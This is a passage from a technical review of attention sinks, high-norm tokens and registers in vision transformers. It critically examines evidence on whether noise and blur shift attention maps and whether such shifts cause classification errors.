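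Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. This is compatible with null sinks because the classifiers read a token's full vector, whereas a head uses only what its value matrix extracts from it. A token can therefore hold a great deal of information and still have a near-zero value in a particular head.

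### Register neurons

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) located the source of the high norms by following token norms through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images. The norms jumped after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the class token attended strongly to the same patches immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that network were consistently very active on these patches. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons register neurons.

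To test whether these neurons cause the sinks, researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to that patch. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

OpenCLIP needed a high-norm token, but it did not have to be where it had formed. Setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere cut the network's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving the activity to an extra token outside the image left accuracy at 71.3%.

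Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found a similar tolerance in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*. CLIP ViT-L/14 usually has two or three very large tokens per image. When Lu and colleagues masked the strongest, another token grew large and became a sink, and when they masked that one, the next took over. They describe the process as a competition in layers 9 and 10, where a token with a slight lead suppresses the others. The leading tokens receive most of the attention by layers 11 and 12, and afterwards their value vectors are much smaller than average, which suggests that they are null sinks.

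With the sinks masked only in the final layers, CLIP's first choice of image was correct for 37.5% of captions in the COCO dataset, up from 35.3%. So a sink that the network needs in its middle layers may be unnecessary, or even harmful, near the end.

Each layer rescales its tokens before computing keys, so a high norm alone doesn't make a token attract attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how high-norm tokens come to attract attention in the language model Llama 2 7B. A few very large components dominate these tokens, so rescaling shrinks their other components to nearly zero. This makes the high-norm tokens nearly identical, with cosine similarities approaching 1. Their keys are therefore almost constant, and a head can learn queries that reliably match them.

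### Where the process starts

The activity of register neurons explains how a token becomes large, but not what distinguishes the patches they fire on. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) looked for an earlier sign of this difference in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*. They selected background patches that received more attention from the class token in DINOv2-L's last layer than any patch of the main object did, then traced them back through the network.

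The patches began to attend unusually strongly to the class token at around layer 13, and this attention peaked at 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them in layers 18 to 20. Ma and colleagues infer that the patches absorb global information from the class token and come to resemble it, which causes the class token to attend to them in later layers.

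They tested this by capping the attention that any patch could give to the class token:

| Cap on patch-to-class attention | Mean norm of the selected patches | Share of class-token attention they receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 0.115 |

Because Ma and colleagues chose the patches for their high attention, almost any disturbance would probably lower that attention somewhat. The steady fall in norm as the cap tightened is better evidence of a causal link. Even with the pathway closed, the selected patches had more than twice the norm of other background patches, whose norm averaged 49. Reading from the class token is therefore a major cause in this network, but not the only one.

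In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) trace this concentration further back, to the training objective. They argue that training with a label for the whole image does not require a network to keep information about an object in that object's patches. Since attention connects all patches, the network can store the information in background patches, which are more numerous. They call this "lazy aggregation".

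One test measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the main object. The figure was 68.4% for a ResNet and 42.7% for a ViT. Restricting all the attention layers of a small ViT to local windows raised its score from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The test compares token vectors, so it doesn't directly show where attention goes.

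### Why registers relocate sinks

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input sequence to give the network somewhere else to store global information. They discarded the registers at the output. Networks trained this way no longer had high-norm patches. With registers, a method that locates objects from DINOv2's features found 55.4% of them in the VOC 2007 photographs, up from 35.3%. For OpenCLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

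A register still has a key and a value, so attention heads can use it as a null sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports that in a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers receive nearly all the attention that had gone to patch and class-token sinks. Most of the register sinks have small values, as null sinks do, while a smaller group has ordinary values and produces rank-one updates. The vertical lines therefore move from the image to the registers, where the sinks still serve both functions.

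Registers don't fix every fault associated with high-norm patches. In Shi and colleagues' test, adding registers to a ViT removed these patches, but the patch most similar to the class token was still usually outside the object. It fell inside the object 41.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% without registers.

In one recent comparison, registers seemed to contribute far more to a network's representations than the high-norm patches they replace. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) removed the most active learned features from each kind of token in layer 8 of DINOv2-small. Removing them from the registers reduced the similarity between the network's original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the high-norm patches.

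Removing the registers' least active features had almost the same effect, at 47.05%, so the drop is weak evidence of what those features represent. The "high-norm" patches in this comparison may also have been close to ordinary ones. Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% of patches by norm, following Darcet and colleagues' figure for DINOv2-g, but Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in the small DINOv2.

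### How far the findings carry across architectures

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments on a wider range of networks. They confirmed the main results for DINOv2-G but found that several did not hold for every network.

High-norm tokens also occur in smaller networks, such as OpenCLIP-B and the small version of DeiT III, a later training recipe for the DeiT family. High attention and high norm do not always coincide. In DINOv2-L, some patches dominated the attention map without standing out in a map of token norms.

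Part of that mismatch may come from where the researchers measured norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues used the output of the last layer. Ma and colleagues report that norms in DINOv2-L drop sharply there, so they measured one layer earlier. A patch could have had a high norm when it became a sink and lost it by the end.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also trained ImageNet classifiers on single tokens, treating the 2% with the highest norms as outliers:

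| Network | Accuracy from a high-norm token (%) | Accuracy from an ordinary token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 69.5 | 59.2 |
| DeiT III-M | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| DINOv2-S | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Swin-S | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| PVT-b2 | 63.5 | 69.3 |

The first three models are standard ViTs with clear outliers, and their high-norm tokens hold more global information than their ordinary tokens. In DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, this difference nearly disappears. Swin and PVT process images in stages of decreasing resolution. Swin's high-norm tokens hold only slightly more global information than its ordinary tokens, and PVT's hold less, although they identify their own position perfectly. The theory that high-norm tokens store global information therefore applies to standard ViTs but not to vision transformers in general.

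### FAN, RVT and DeiT

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* tests DINOv2, OpenCLIP, CLIP, EVA and networks trained with LeJEPA, but not FAN, RVT or DeiT. Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. measured token norms and trained classifiers on DeiT III, but neither group reported the value norms or update ranks that separate null sinks from broadcast sinks. No one appears to have published these measurements for FAN-B-Hybrid or RVT-B, the networks in which Guo et al. described overfocusing.

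Results from standard ViTs may not transfer to RVT and FAN-B-Hybrid. Ma and colleagues propose that sinks in DINOv2-L begin with patches attending to the class token, but RVT has no class token, so its sinks cannot begin this way. FAN-B-Hybrid is partly convolutional, and changes to the basic ViT design can alter what high-norm tokens contain, as in Swin and PVT.

The vertical lines in Guo and colleagues' maps therefore do not show whether the chosen tokens carry information. If the tokens are null sinks, the heads add almost nothing, and forcing the heads to spread their attention could add unwanted content to every token. If the tokens are broadcast sinks, the heads add a shared vector, which may depend on the image or be nearly constant. The tokens may also be ordinary patches that the network relies on too heavily, which is closest to what "overfocusing" suggests. A map averaged over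 heads can combine all three cases in a single column. Computing the value norm and stable rank for each head of FAN-B-Hybrid would help to separate them without retraining.

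## How noise and blur change where attention goes

Noise and blur change pixels, but the model computes attention weights from queries and keys. A corruption therefore passes through several computations before it can move a vertical line in the attention map. Some of these computations damp its effect, and others amplify it.

### From pixels to logits

In a standard ViT, the first step is linear. Let $x$ be a patch's pixel values, $n$ the change that the corruption makes to them, $E$ the embedding matrix and $p$ the position vector. The corrupted token is then

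$$E(x+n) + p = (Ex + p) + En$$

Noise $n$ shifts the token by $En$ but leaves its position vector unchanged. A head that attends only by position therefore starts from an undisturbed signal. The relation is less simple in FAN-B-Hybrid, because its first two stages are convolutional.

Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, so it adds fine detail to every patch, even one of plain sky. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average brightness of a patch's 256 pixels changes by only about 0.1/√256 = 0.006, because most of the errors cancel. If a filter splits the pixels into two halves in a fine checkerboard pattern and subtracts one half's average from the other's, the noise changes its output by about 0.013. That is also small, but the filter's output on plain sky without noise is zero, so the noise creates a texture signal where none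 existed.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels to 0.7% of the original, but only to 93% for stripes that repeat every 32 pixels. Blur therefore greatly changes a patch of grass and barely changes plain sky, whereas noise disturbs both.

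The network next computes queries and keys from the altered tokens. If these change by $\Delta q_i$ and $\Delta k_j$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\Delta q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The middle term helps explain why a whole vertical line can vanish at once. Every row of the map uses the same key for token $j$. In an overfocused map, most queries also match the same key, so a change in that key alters the logit by a similar amount in every row, and the whole column brightens or fades.

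### When softmax resists a disturbance

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a corruption that raises every logit in a row equally leaves the weights unchanged. Unequal changes can reorder the weights. The earlier row had dot products of 16, 8, 0 and −8 and weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If noise lowers the first dot product by 6 and raises the second by 6, the logits become 1.25, 1.75, 0 and −1. The weights become 0.33, 0.54, 0.09 and 0.03, so the second token now gets the most attention.

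For small changes, the derivative of softmax gives the effect directly. If $a_j$ is the weight of token $j$ in one row, then

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = a_j(\delta_{jk} - a_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's own logit increases its weight at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$, and raising a rival's logit reduces it at the rate $a_j a_k$. For the first token in the clean row above, these rates are 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23 and, for the second token as the rival, 0.64 × 0.24 = 0.15. The first rate is highest when the token has half the weight, and it approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1.

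The table shows how a two-token attention row changes when a corruption shifts the difference between the logits by 0.5 in favour of the weaker token. The last column gives the largest possible ratio of weight change to logit change for very small disturbances. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) show in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that this ratio equals $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smaller weight.

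| Clean weights | Logit gap | Weights after the shift | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 3.89 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.50 |

The same disturbance barely affects the dominant token in the first row but reverses the order of the tokens in the last. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the ratio cannot exceed one half for any number of tokens. A row with many tokens approaches this limit when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally.

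Uniform attention is also insensitive, with a ratio of $1/N$, or about 0.005 for 196 tokens. In a large ViT, Yudin and colleagues found that the least sensitive attention rows had their weight either almost entirely on one token or spread almost evenly. They conclude that sufficiently concentrated attention has a stabilising effect.

That seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' hypothesis that overfocused attention is especially fragile. Both can be right, because fragility depends on how large the gap between the leading token and the runner-up is relative to the disturbance. The gap is usually wide when attention concentrates on one token, but when it concentrates on a few tokens with similar logits, the gaps among them are narrow and their order can change easily.

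A token's weight can also change a lot without changing which token has the most weight. Suppose one of 196 tokens has half the weight and the others share the rest equally. Lowering that token's logit by 1 cuts its weight from 0.50 to 0.27, which is still 72 times the weight of any other token.

Replacing a whole set of important tokens takes a much larger disturbance. If five tokens share 95% of the weight equally and the other 191 share the remaining 5% equally, the logit of each of the five is about 6.6 higher than that of each background token. That gap must close before a background token can receive as much weight as one of the five. If the attention maps of FAN-B-Hybrid are anywhere near this concentrated, the complete change of tokens that Guo and colleagues describe must come from large changes in the logits, not from small errors that softmax magnifies.

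Yudin and colleagues also trained networks to make attention less sensitive by penalising the most sensitive row in each head. A limit of 0.1 on their sensitivity measure, for example, would force the largest weight in a row to be either below 0.11 or above 0.89. On the small images of CIFAR-100, one version of the penalty raised a ViT-B's accuracy under a four-step adversarial attack from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. They did not test noise or blur, but the result shows that a method can improve adversarial robustness while permitting very concentrated rows.

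### What reaches the next layer

Corruption changes the values as well as the weights. The output for token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j$$

The second sum remains even if the attention map doesn't change, and concentrated attention makes it larger. Suppose noise adds an independent random error of length $r$ to each of 196 value vectors. Uniform attention averages these errors, leaving an error of length about $r/14$ in each output. If all tokens attend to a single token instead, every output receives that token's full error.

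Yudin and colleagues' bound on the sensitivity of a whole attention head includes both effects. One term depends on the sensitivity of softmax and shrinks when attention is concentrated. The other is the norm of the attention map, which is 1 for a uniform map and rises to √196 = 14 when every row puts all its attention on the same token. When rows concentrate on the same token, the weights can therefore be stable while the output depends heavily on that token's content. A null sink largely avoids this problem if its value vector stays close to zero on the corrupted image.

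The residual connection adds the altered output to a token that already carries its own error, and the next layer computes new queries and keys from the sum. Errors can therefore build up with depth, although later layers can filter some out.

*SATA* (Nikzad, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of a build-up. It compares the class token's attention on clean and corrupted images, averaged over ImageNet-C's corruption types and severities, and finds that the similarity drops sharply in the network's later blocks. However, the measurements come from a DeiT-B modified to merge some tokens in those same blocks, which may have contributed to the drop. The paper also reports that this modification raised DeiT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9% without any retraining. Such a large gain from merging tokens is hard to believe, and it weakens confidence in the paper's other measurements.

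### Comparing clean and noisy maps

Guo and colleagues tested attention stability across all of ImageNet by passing each image and a corrupted copy through FAN-B-Hybrid and computing the cosine similarity between the two attention maps in every layer. They compared each head separately, so averaging did not hide what individual heads do.

Guo and colleagues call the resulting similarity "extremely low" and plot its distribution without giving an average. Their two remedies, which later sections explain, raised the similarity. In the example maps, the bright columns also appear in different places on the clean and noisy images. According to the supplement, the shift appears in all the intermediate layers, including early ones where overfocusing is mild, so overfocusing can't be the only reason the maps change.

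Gaussian noise is the only corruption they name in this comparison, and all their example maps of corrupted images use it. The supplement also reports classification errors and segmentation results for other corruptions, such as defocus blur and impulse noise, but these do not measure where attention went. Their evidence for the second claim, that corruption changes which tokens receive the attention, is therefore limited to Gaussian noise.

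*Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (2022) shows attention maps for a wider range of corruptions, including noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. It compares standard self-attention in a version of RVT with three variants of a proposed replacement. The maps from standard self-attention were usually the least stable. One variant gave consistent maps, but they were less sharp than those of the other two. The maps are selected examples without measurements, so they suggest that instability extends beyond noise but don't show how common or severe it is.

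When only part of an image is corrupted, attention may hardly shift. Gu and colleagues corrupted individual patches and traced DeiT's attention through all its layers. Corrupted background patches drew some attention, but most attention stayed on the main object. This is consistent with the results for whole-image corruption, which may change every key at once.

### What cosine similarity misses

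In the simplest case, a row puts all its weight on one token and corruption moves that weight to another, so the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0. The same shift gives a very different similarity when attention is less concentrated. In the table below, the highest-weighted token in a 196-token row swaps weights with one of the other tokens, which all start with equal weights.

| Weight of the leading token | Cosine similarity after the swap |
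|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 |

In every case, the network now gives the most weight to a different token. The score mostly reflects how much weight moved, so a network with more even attention will look more stable even if its most heavily weighted token changes just as often. Its weights do change less, but this does not show that the network is better at finding the same content in a corrupted image.

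When attention is uniform or purely diagonal, the maps are perfectly stable because they don't depend on the image. The score is therefore 1 for any two images, even a cat and a bus.

When attention is partly diagonal, the similarity between the clean and noisy maps can stay high even if the rest of the map changes completely. Suppose 70% of a token's attention goes to itself and 30% to one other token, and noise shifts that 30% to a different token. All the attention that depended on content has moved, but the cosine similarity is still 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84. This matters for the Attention Diversification Loss, one of the two remedies, because Guo and colleagues attribute its gain in stability to the diagonal pattern it produces.

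Cosine similarity can also stay high when the leading token's share of attention changes a lot. In the earlier example, one token's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, but the cosine similarity between the two rows is still 0.99. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows gives the share of attention that has moved, which is 23% here.

A low score may exaggerate the effect on the network. Suppose a head uses one background patch as a null sink on the clean image and another on the noisy image. The attention map changes almost completely, but the head's output barely changes because both value vectors are near zero. Lu and colleagues' masking experiments showed that CLIP can replace one sink with another. It is unknown whether noise has the same effect in FAN-B-Hybrid.

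The scores would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the similarity between the attention maps of two unrelated clean images. For example, if unrelated images score 0.10, a clean–noisy score of 0.60 means that attention has kept much of what was specific to the image. But a clean–noisy score of 0.82 would be very weak evidence of this if unrelated images already score 0.80. Guo and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in stability comes from attention that tracks content.

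*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compares three groups of small ViTs trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One group learned to copy the attention maps of a masked autoencoder, another started from the autoencoder's weights, and the third started from random weights and had no teacher. The table gives the average row entropy, before division by $\ln N$, and the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted images for attention maps, queries and keys.

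| Training | Row entropy | Attention similarity | Query similarity | Key similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied attention maps | 3.61 | 0.810 | 0.795 | 0.760 |
| Started from the autoencoder's weights | 4.14 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| No teacher | 4.34 | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.736 |

The networks with the most concentrated attention were also the most stable, which is evidence against a general link between concentration and fragility. Their queries and keys were more stable too, so the difference in stability arose before softmax.

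These networks were not overfocused, however. An entropy of 3.61 corresponds to an even spread over about 37 tokens, and the most concentrated maps also had the least similar rows. Park and colleagues found that another network trained to fill in hidden patches attended mostly to nearby areas. If the copied maps do the same, their stability may come partly from position, which noise and blur don't change. Ponnock's results suggest that concentrated attention isn't always fragile, but Ponnock didn't test maps in which nearly all rows depend on the same few tokens.

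### Blur and noise in the same network

Blur and noise affect pixels differently, so a network may need to cope with them in different ways. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined both in a ViT-B/16 already trained to classify ImageNet. They fine-tuned separate copies on Gaussian blur with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4, and on Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C severities 1, 2 and 4, using 10,000 images for each strength. "Adversarial" in the title refers to these ordinary corruptions, not to changes that an attacker designs.

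The original network was 64.9% accurate on new blurred images. The copies trained on weak, medium and strong blur reached 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. Training on noise also improved accuracy on new noisy images, and more severe training noise gave larger gains.

Training on either blur or noise made little or no difference to accuracy on severe cases of the other. Accuracy on clean images also hardly changed. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 65% has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the ten-point gain on blur is clear, but the test could have missed a small benefit from training on the other corruption.

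Training on blur did not help the network with noise. It should have helped if it had simply taught the network to rely on coarse shapes, because noise mostly damages fine detail. This suggests that the network learned something more specific to each corruption, so Guo and colleagues' findings about attention under Gaussian noise may not hold for blur.

Gao and colleagues also computed the average row entropy in each layer for original and corrupted images. Blur and noise each changed the entropy in one direction in the first layers and in the opposite direction in later layers. An average over all layers could therefore hide changes that cancel each other out.

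These results do not establish whether blur or noise makes attention more concentrated in any given layer, because the paper is inconsistent about how it calculates the entropy difference. It interprets the early negative difference as more concentrated attention on the corrupted image, which implies that the difference is the corrupted image's entropy minus the original's. It then interprets a large positive difference under blur as lower entropy on the blurred image, which implies the reverse subtraction.

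The comparison between networks is easier to interpret. Under blur, the entropy difference was largest in the original network, so training on blur changed how attention responded to blur. Under noise, the original network differed from the others mainly in layers 2 to 5, and the effect faded in later layers. Even a clear entropy result would not show where attention went, because a row's entropy stays the same when its peak moves from one token to another.

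Fine-tuning on blur did not make the network's internal features noticeably more stable. Gao and colleagues split the output of the second-to-last layer into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and measured how similar these features were between clean and blurred versions of the same images. The similarities had almost the same distribution in the original network and in the copy fine-tuned on the strongest blur, although the copy was ten percentage points more accurate on blurred images.

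## Whether shifted attention causes wrong predictions

Noise in an image shifts attention and lowers accuracy, but the shift need not cause the drop in accuracy. Noise alters queries and keys, which shifts attention, but it also damages the content that the classifier needs, which would lower accuracy even if the shift did no harm. The third claim is true only if the network would make fewer mistakes on the same corrupted images if its attention stayed where it was on the clean ones.

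### Replacing patches with noise

Guo, Stutz and Schiele, who described token overfocusing, also made the most direct case that unstable attention reduces accuracy. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (2023), they altered a random 10% of the patches in an example image, or about 20 of 196, and recorded the confidence of RVT-Ti, the Tiny version of RVT, in the correct class.

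| Change to 10% of the patches | Confidence in the correct class (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Noise added at the highest ImageNet-C severity | 61.3 |
| Patches replaced with random noise | 17.3 |
| Small changes designed to mislead the network | 3.1 |

Replacing the patches cut confidence by 46.5 percentage points, although the paper's text also gives the figure as 56.5. Attention also shifted, with a cosine similarity of 0.43 between the clean and altered attention maps for this image, averaged over the layers. A histogram for the whole ImageNet validation set shows that such shifts are common. With 100 random choices of patches per image, accuracy ranged from about 60% to 75% depending on which patches the noise replaced, compared with 79.2% on intact images.

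Guo and colleagues conclude that the attention shifts have a "direct and severe impact on accuracy". But their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shifts from the effect of losing image content. Replacing a patch deletes everything it showed, while adding noise leaves much of it visible, and added noise lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. They explain this small drop by saying that noisy patches still hold plenty of information, which the network can relate to neighbouring patches, and this explanation doesn't require attention to play any special part.

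The attention similarity under added noise would help decide between the two explanations. If attention shifted about as much under added noise as under replacement, while confidence barely fell, the shift could not be the main cause of the 46.5-point drop.

### Training against the most damaging patches

The same paper proposes a training method called RSPC, for "reducing sensitivity to patch corruptions". It trains the classifier $F$ together with a small second network $C$, which chooses the patches to replace. $C$ scores every patch and selects the top 10%. If $M$ is a mask that equals 1 on the patches that stay and 0 on the selected ones, and $\delta$ is random noise, the altered image is

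$$\hat{x} = M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot \delta$$

Both versions of the image pass through the classifier. An alignment loss measures how far apart their features are, averaged over the $L$ attention layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert F_l(x) - F_l(\hat{x})\rVert^2$$

The two networks then pull in opposite directions:

$$\min_F \max_C \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(x) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(x,\hat{x})\right]$$

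$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the alignment. Each training step updates $C$ to increase the distance between the features, and updates $F$ to reduce it while still classifying the clean image correctly. $C$ tends to select patches on key parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes.

On ImageNet, RSPC improved both clean accuracy and mCE in all six of the RVT and FAN networks that Guo and colleagues tested:

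| Network | Clean accuracy (%), before and after | mCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti | 79.2 → 79.5 | 57.0 → 55.7 |
| FAN-T-Hybrid | 80.1 → 80.3 | 58.3 → 57.2 |
| RVT-S | 81.9 → 82.2 | 49.4 → 48.4 |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 83.5 → 83.6 | 48.5 → 47.5 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 → 82.8 | 46.8 → 45.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 → 84.2 | 46.1 → 44.5 |

It also lowered the mCE of DeiT-Ti by 1.4 points and that of Swin-T from 62.0 to 61.0.

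The method lowered the mCE of FAN-B-Hybrid from 48.1 to 46.8 even when Guo and colleagues excluded the three noise corruptions from the score. This matters because the method exposes the network to noise during training, so a gain on noisy test images alone would be weak evidence. Attention also became more stable. In the example image, the similarity between the clean and altered attention maps rose from 0.43 to 0.91.

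In a control experiment on FAN-B-Hybrid, most of the improvement came from choosing damaging patches. Adding altered images to the training set without aligning features lowered the mCE from 46.1 to 45.8. Aligning features on randomly chosen patches lowered it to 45.6, and aligning them on the patches that $C$ selected lowered it to 44.5.

None of these variants isolates the effect of attention, because the loss aligns features. Each layer computes its queries and keys from the previous layer's features, so if training makes those features nearly the same for the clean and altered images, the attention map will also be nearly the same, whether or not it affects the prediction. Matching features in the last layers would also stabilise the classifier's output directly. The RSPC results are evidence that stable features improve robustness, but the more stable attention may be a by-product.

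### When a shift helps

Fixed attention would be a disadvantage if the patch it relied on became unreadable. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, each with a single number as its value. Positive numbers favour the correct class. On the clean image, the values are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the output is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Noise then changes the first value to −1 and leaves the second unchanged. With the original weights, the output is −0.6, which favours the wrong class. If the weights shift to 0.2 and 0.8, the output is 0.6, which still favours the correct class.

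Gu and colleagues found signs of this in DeiT. The experiment that produced the whole-image results above also included tests in which they corrupted only some of the 196 patches, again with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. They used 10,000 images that both DeiT and a ResNet of similar size, trained with the same recipe, classified correctly when clean. The table gives the percentage that each network misclassified after corruption.

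| Corrupted patches | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 96 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 31.6 |
| 160 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| 196 (all) | 38.9 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |

Gu and colleagues attribute DeiT's advantage to attention. In their example images, DeiT gave less weight to corrupted patches that covered the main object, while ResNet's feature maps hardly changed. They did not measure how often DeiT gave corrupted patches less weight across the whole test set.

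The error rates still fit their explanation. If part of DeiT's advantage comes from shifting attention to undamaged patches, that advantage should shrink when there are none left. With 96 corrupted patches, DeiT-small made 41% as many errors as ResNet-50, but with every patch corrupted it made 78% as many. DeiT-tiny's errors rose from 46% to 91% of ResNet-18's.

Other shifts should make almost no difference. For example, when attention moves from one null sink to another, the head adds almost nothing before or after the move. A move between broadcast sinks may also have little effect if the sinks add much the same vector for every image, as they do in DINOv2-G. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that, on the tasks it tested, networks needed plausible register values but not the exact values for each image.

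### When a shift does harm

The clearest examples of harmful attention shifts involve adversarial patches, whose pixels an attacker optimises to cause an error. One patch covering about 0.5% of each image caused DeiT-small to misclassify 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 to misclassify 30.6%. Two patches raised these rates to 95.4% and 59.3%. Gu and colleagues found that the patches drew DeiT's attention away from the object.

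They also tested MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts images into patches as a ViT does but has no attention. Its error rate under the one-patch attack was 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. This result and their finding that smoother attention weights made DeiT harder to attack are fairly good evidence that attention contributes to the errors adversarial patches cause.

Results from adversarial patches are much weaker evidence about noise and blur. An attacker can search for pixels that both attract attention and carry misleading content, while ordinary noise is not chosen this way. Robustness to patches also doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions. Swin networks resisted adversarial patches about as well as convolutional networks did, yet Swin-B has a worse mCE than DeiT-B.

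Even adversarial attacks can cause errors without visibly shifting the final attention map. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) placed adversarial patches in images and found cases where DeiT-B misclassified the image although the last layer's map changed only slightly, because a patch can act on attention in any layer. Most maps that illustrate overfocusing come from the last layer, so they could miss a harmful shift in an earlier layer. They can also show shifts that do no harm.

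### Stable attention with lower robustness

Among Ponnock's three groups of small ViTs, the networks that had learned to copy a teacher's attention maps had the most stable attention but the lowest scores on ImageNet-C. If shifted attention were the main cause of errors under corruption, networks with more stable attention should usually score higher.

| Training | Attention similarity, clean and corrupted | ImageNet-C score (higher is better) |
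|---|---|---|
| Copied attention maps | 0.810 | 0.707–0.712 |
| Started from the autoencoder's weights | 0.742 | 0.755 |
| No teacher | 0.750 | 0.722 |

The network without a teacher did slightly better on ImageNet-C than the three that copied attention, even though it was less accurate on clean images (about 85% compared with 88%). The comparison is small, with only one network tested on ImageNet-C in each of the last two groups. The network without a teacher also came last on other datasets, such as drawings and new photographs of the same classes.

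Robustness also improved without any visible change in how attention was distributed. One attention-copying network scored 0.645 on ImageNet-C after an early-stopping rule ended its training at epoch 145 of 300. When Ponnock retrained it for all 300 epochs, the score rose to 0.707, although the similarity between attention rows hardly changed after epoch 24. Clean accuracy also rose by six points, so much of the robustness gain probably came from the network being better in general.

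### Lost information

Corruption can cause errors that don't involve attention. ResNets, which have no self-attention, made more errors than DeiT at every level of corruption in Gu and colleagues' comparison. If a strong blur removes the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog, a model can't recover them by changing where it attends.

Still, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is gone. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. In each, a vision transformer encodes the image and passes the resulting tokens to a language model. The researchers averaged the image tokens and trained a linear classifier on clean images to recognise five types of scene. Averaged over the three models, the classifier was 94.5% accurate on clean images and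 57.6% accurate on corrupted ones.

They then rescaled each feature of the corrupted images so that its mean and spread matched those of clean images:

$$T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This raised accuracy to 84.0%, recovering about 70% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Most of the information about the scene had therefore survived, but in a form the classifier could no longer use. The correction was applied after the vision transformer had run, so it did not change any attention map in the encoder.

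Recognising one of five scene types requires little detail, and the result doesn't extend to harder tasks. When the researchers applied the same kind of correction to every image token, the models did not get better at answering detailed questions about real-world photographs. Corruption had changed each token differently, and averaging the tokens had cancelled most of those differences. A classifier that averages its tokens, as RVT does, may benefit from the same cancellation.

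### Training data

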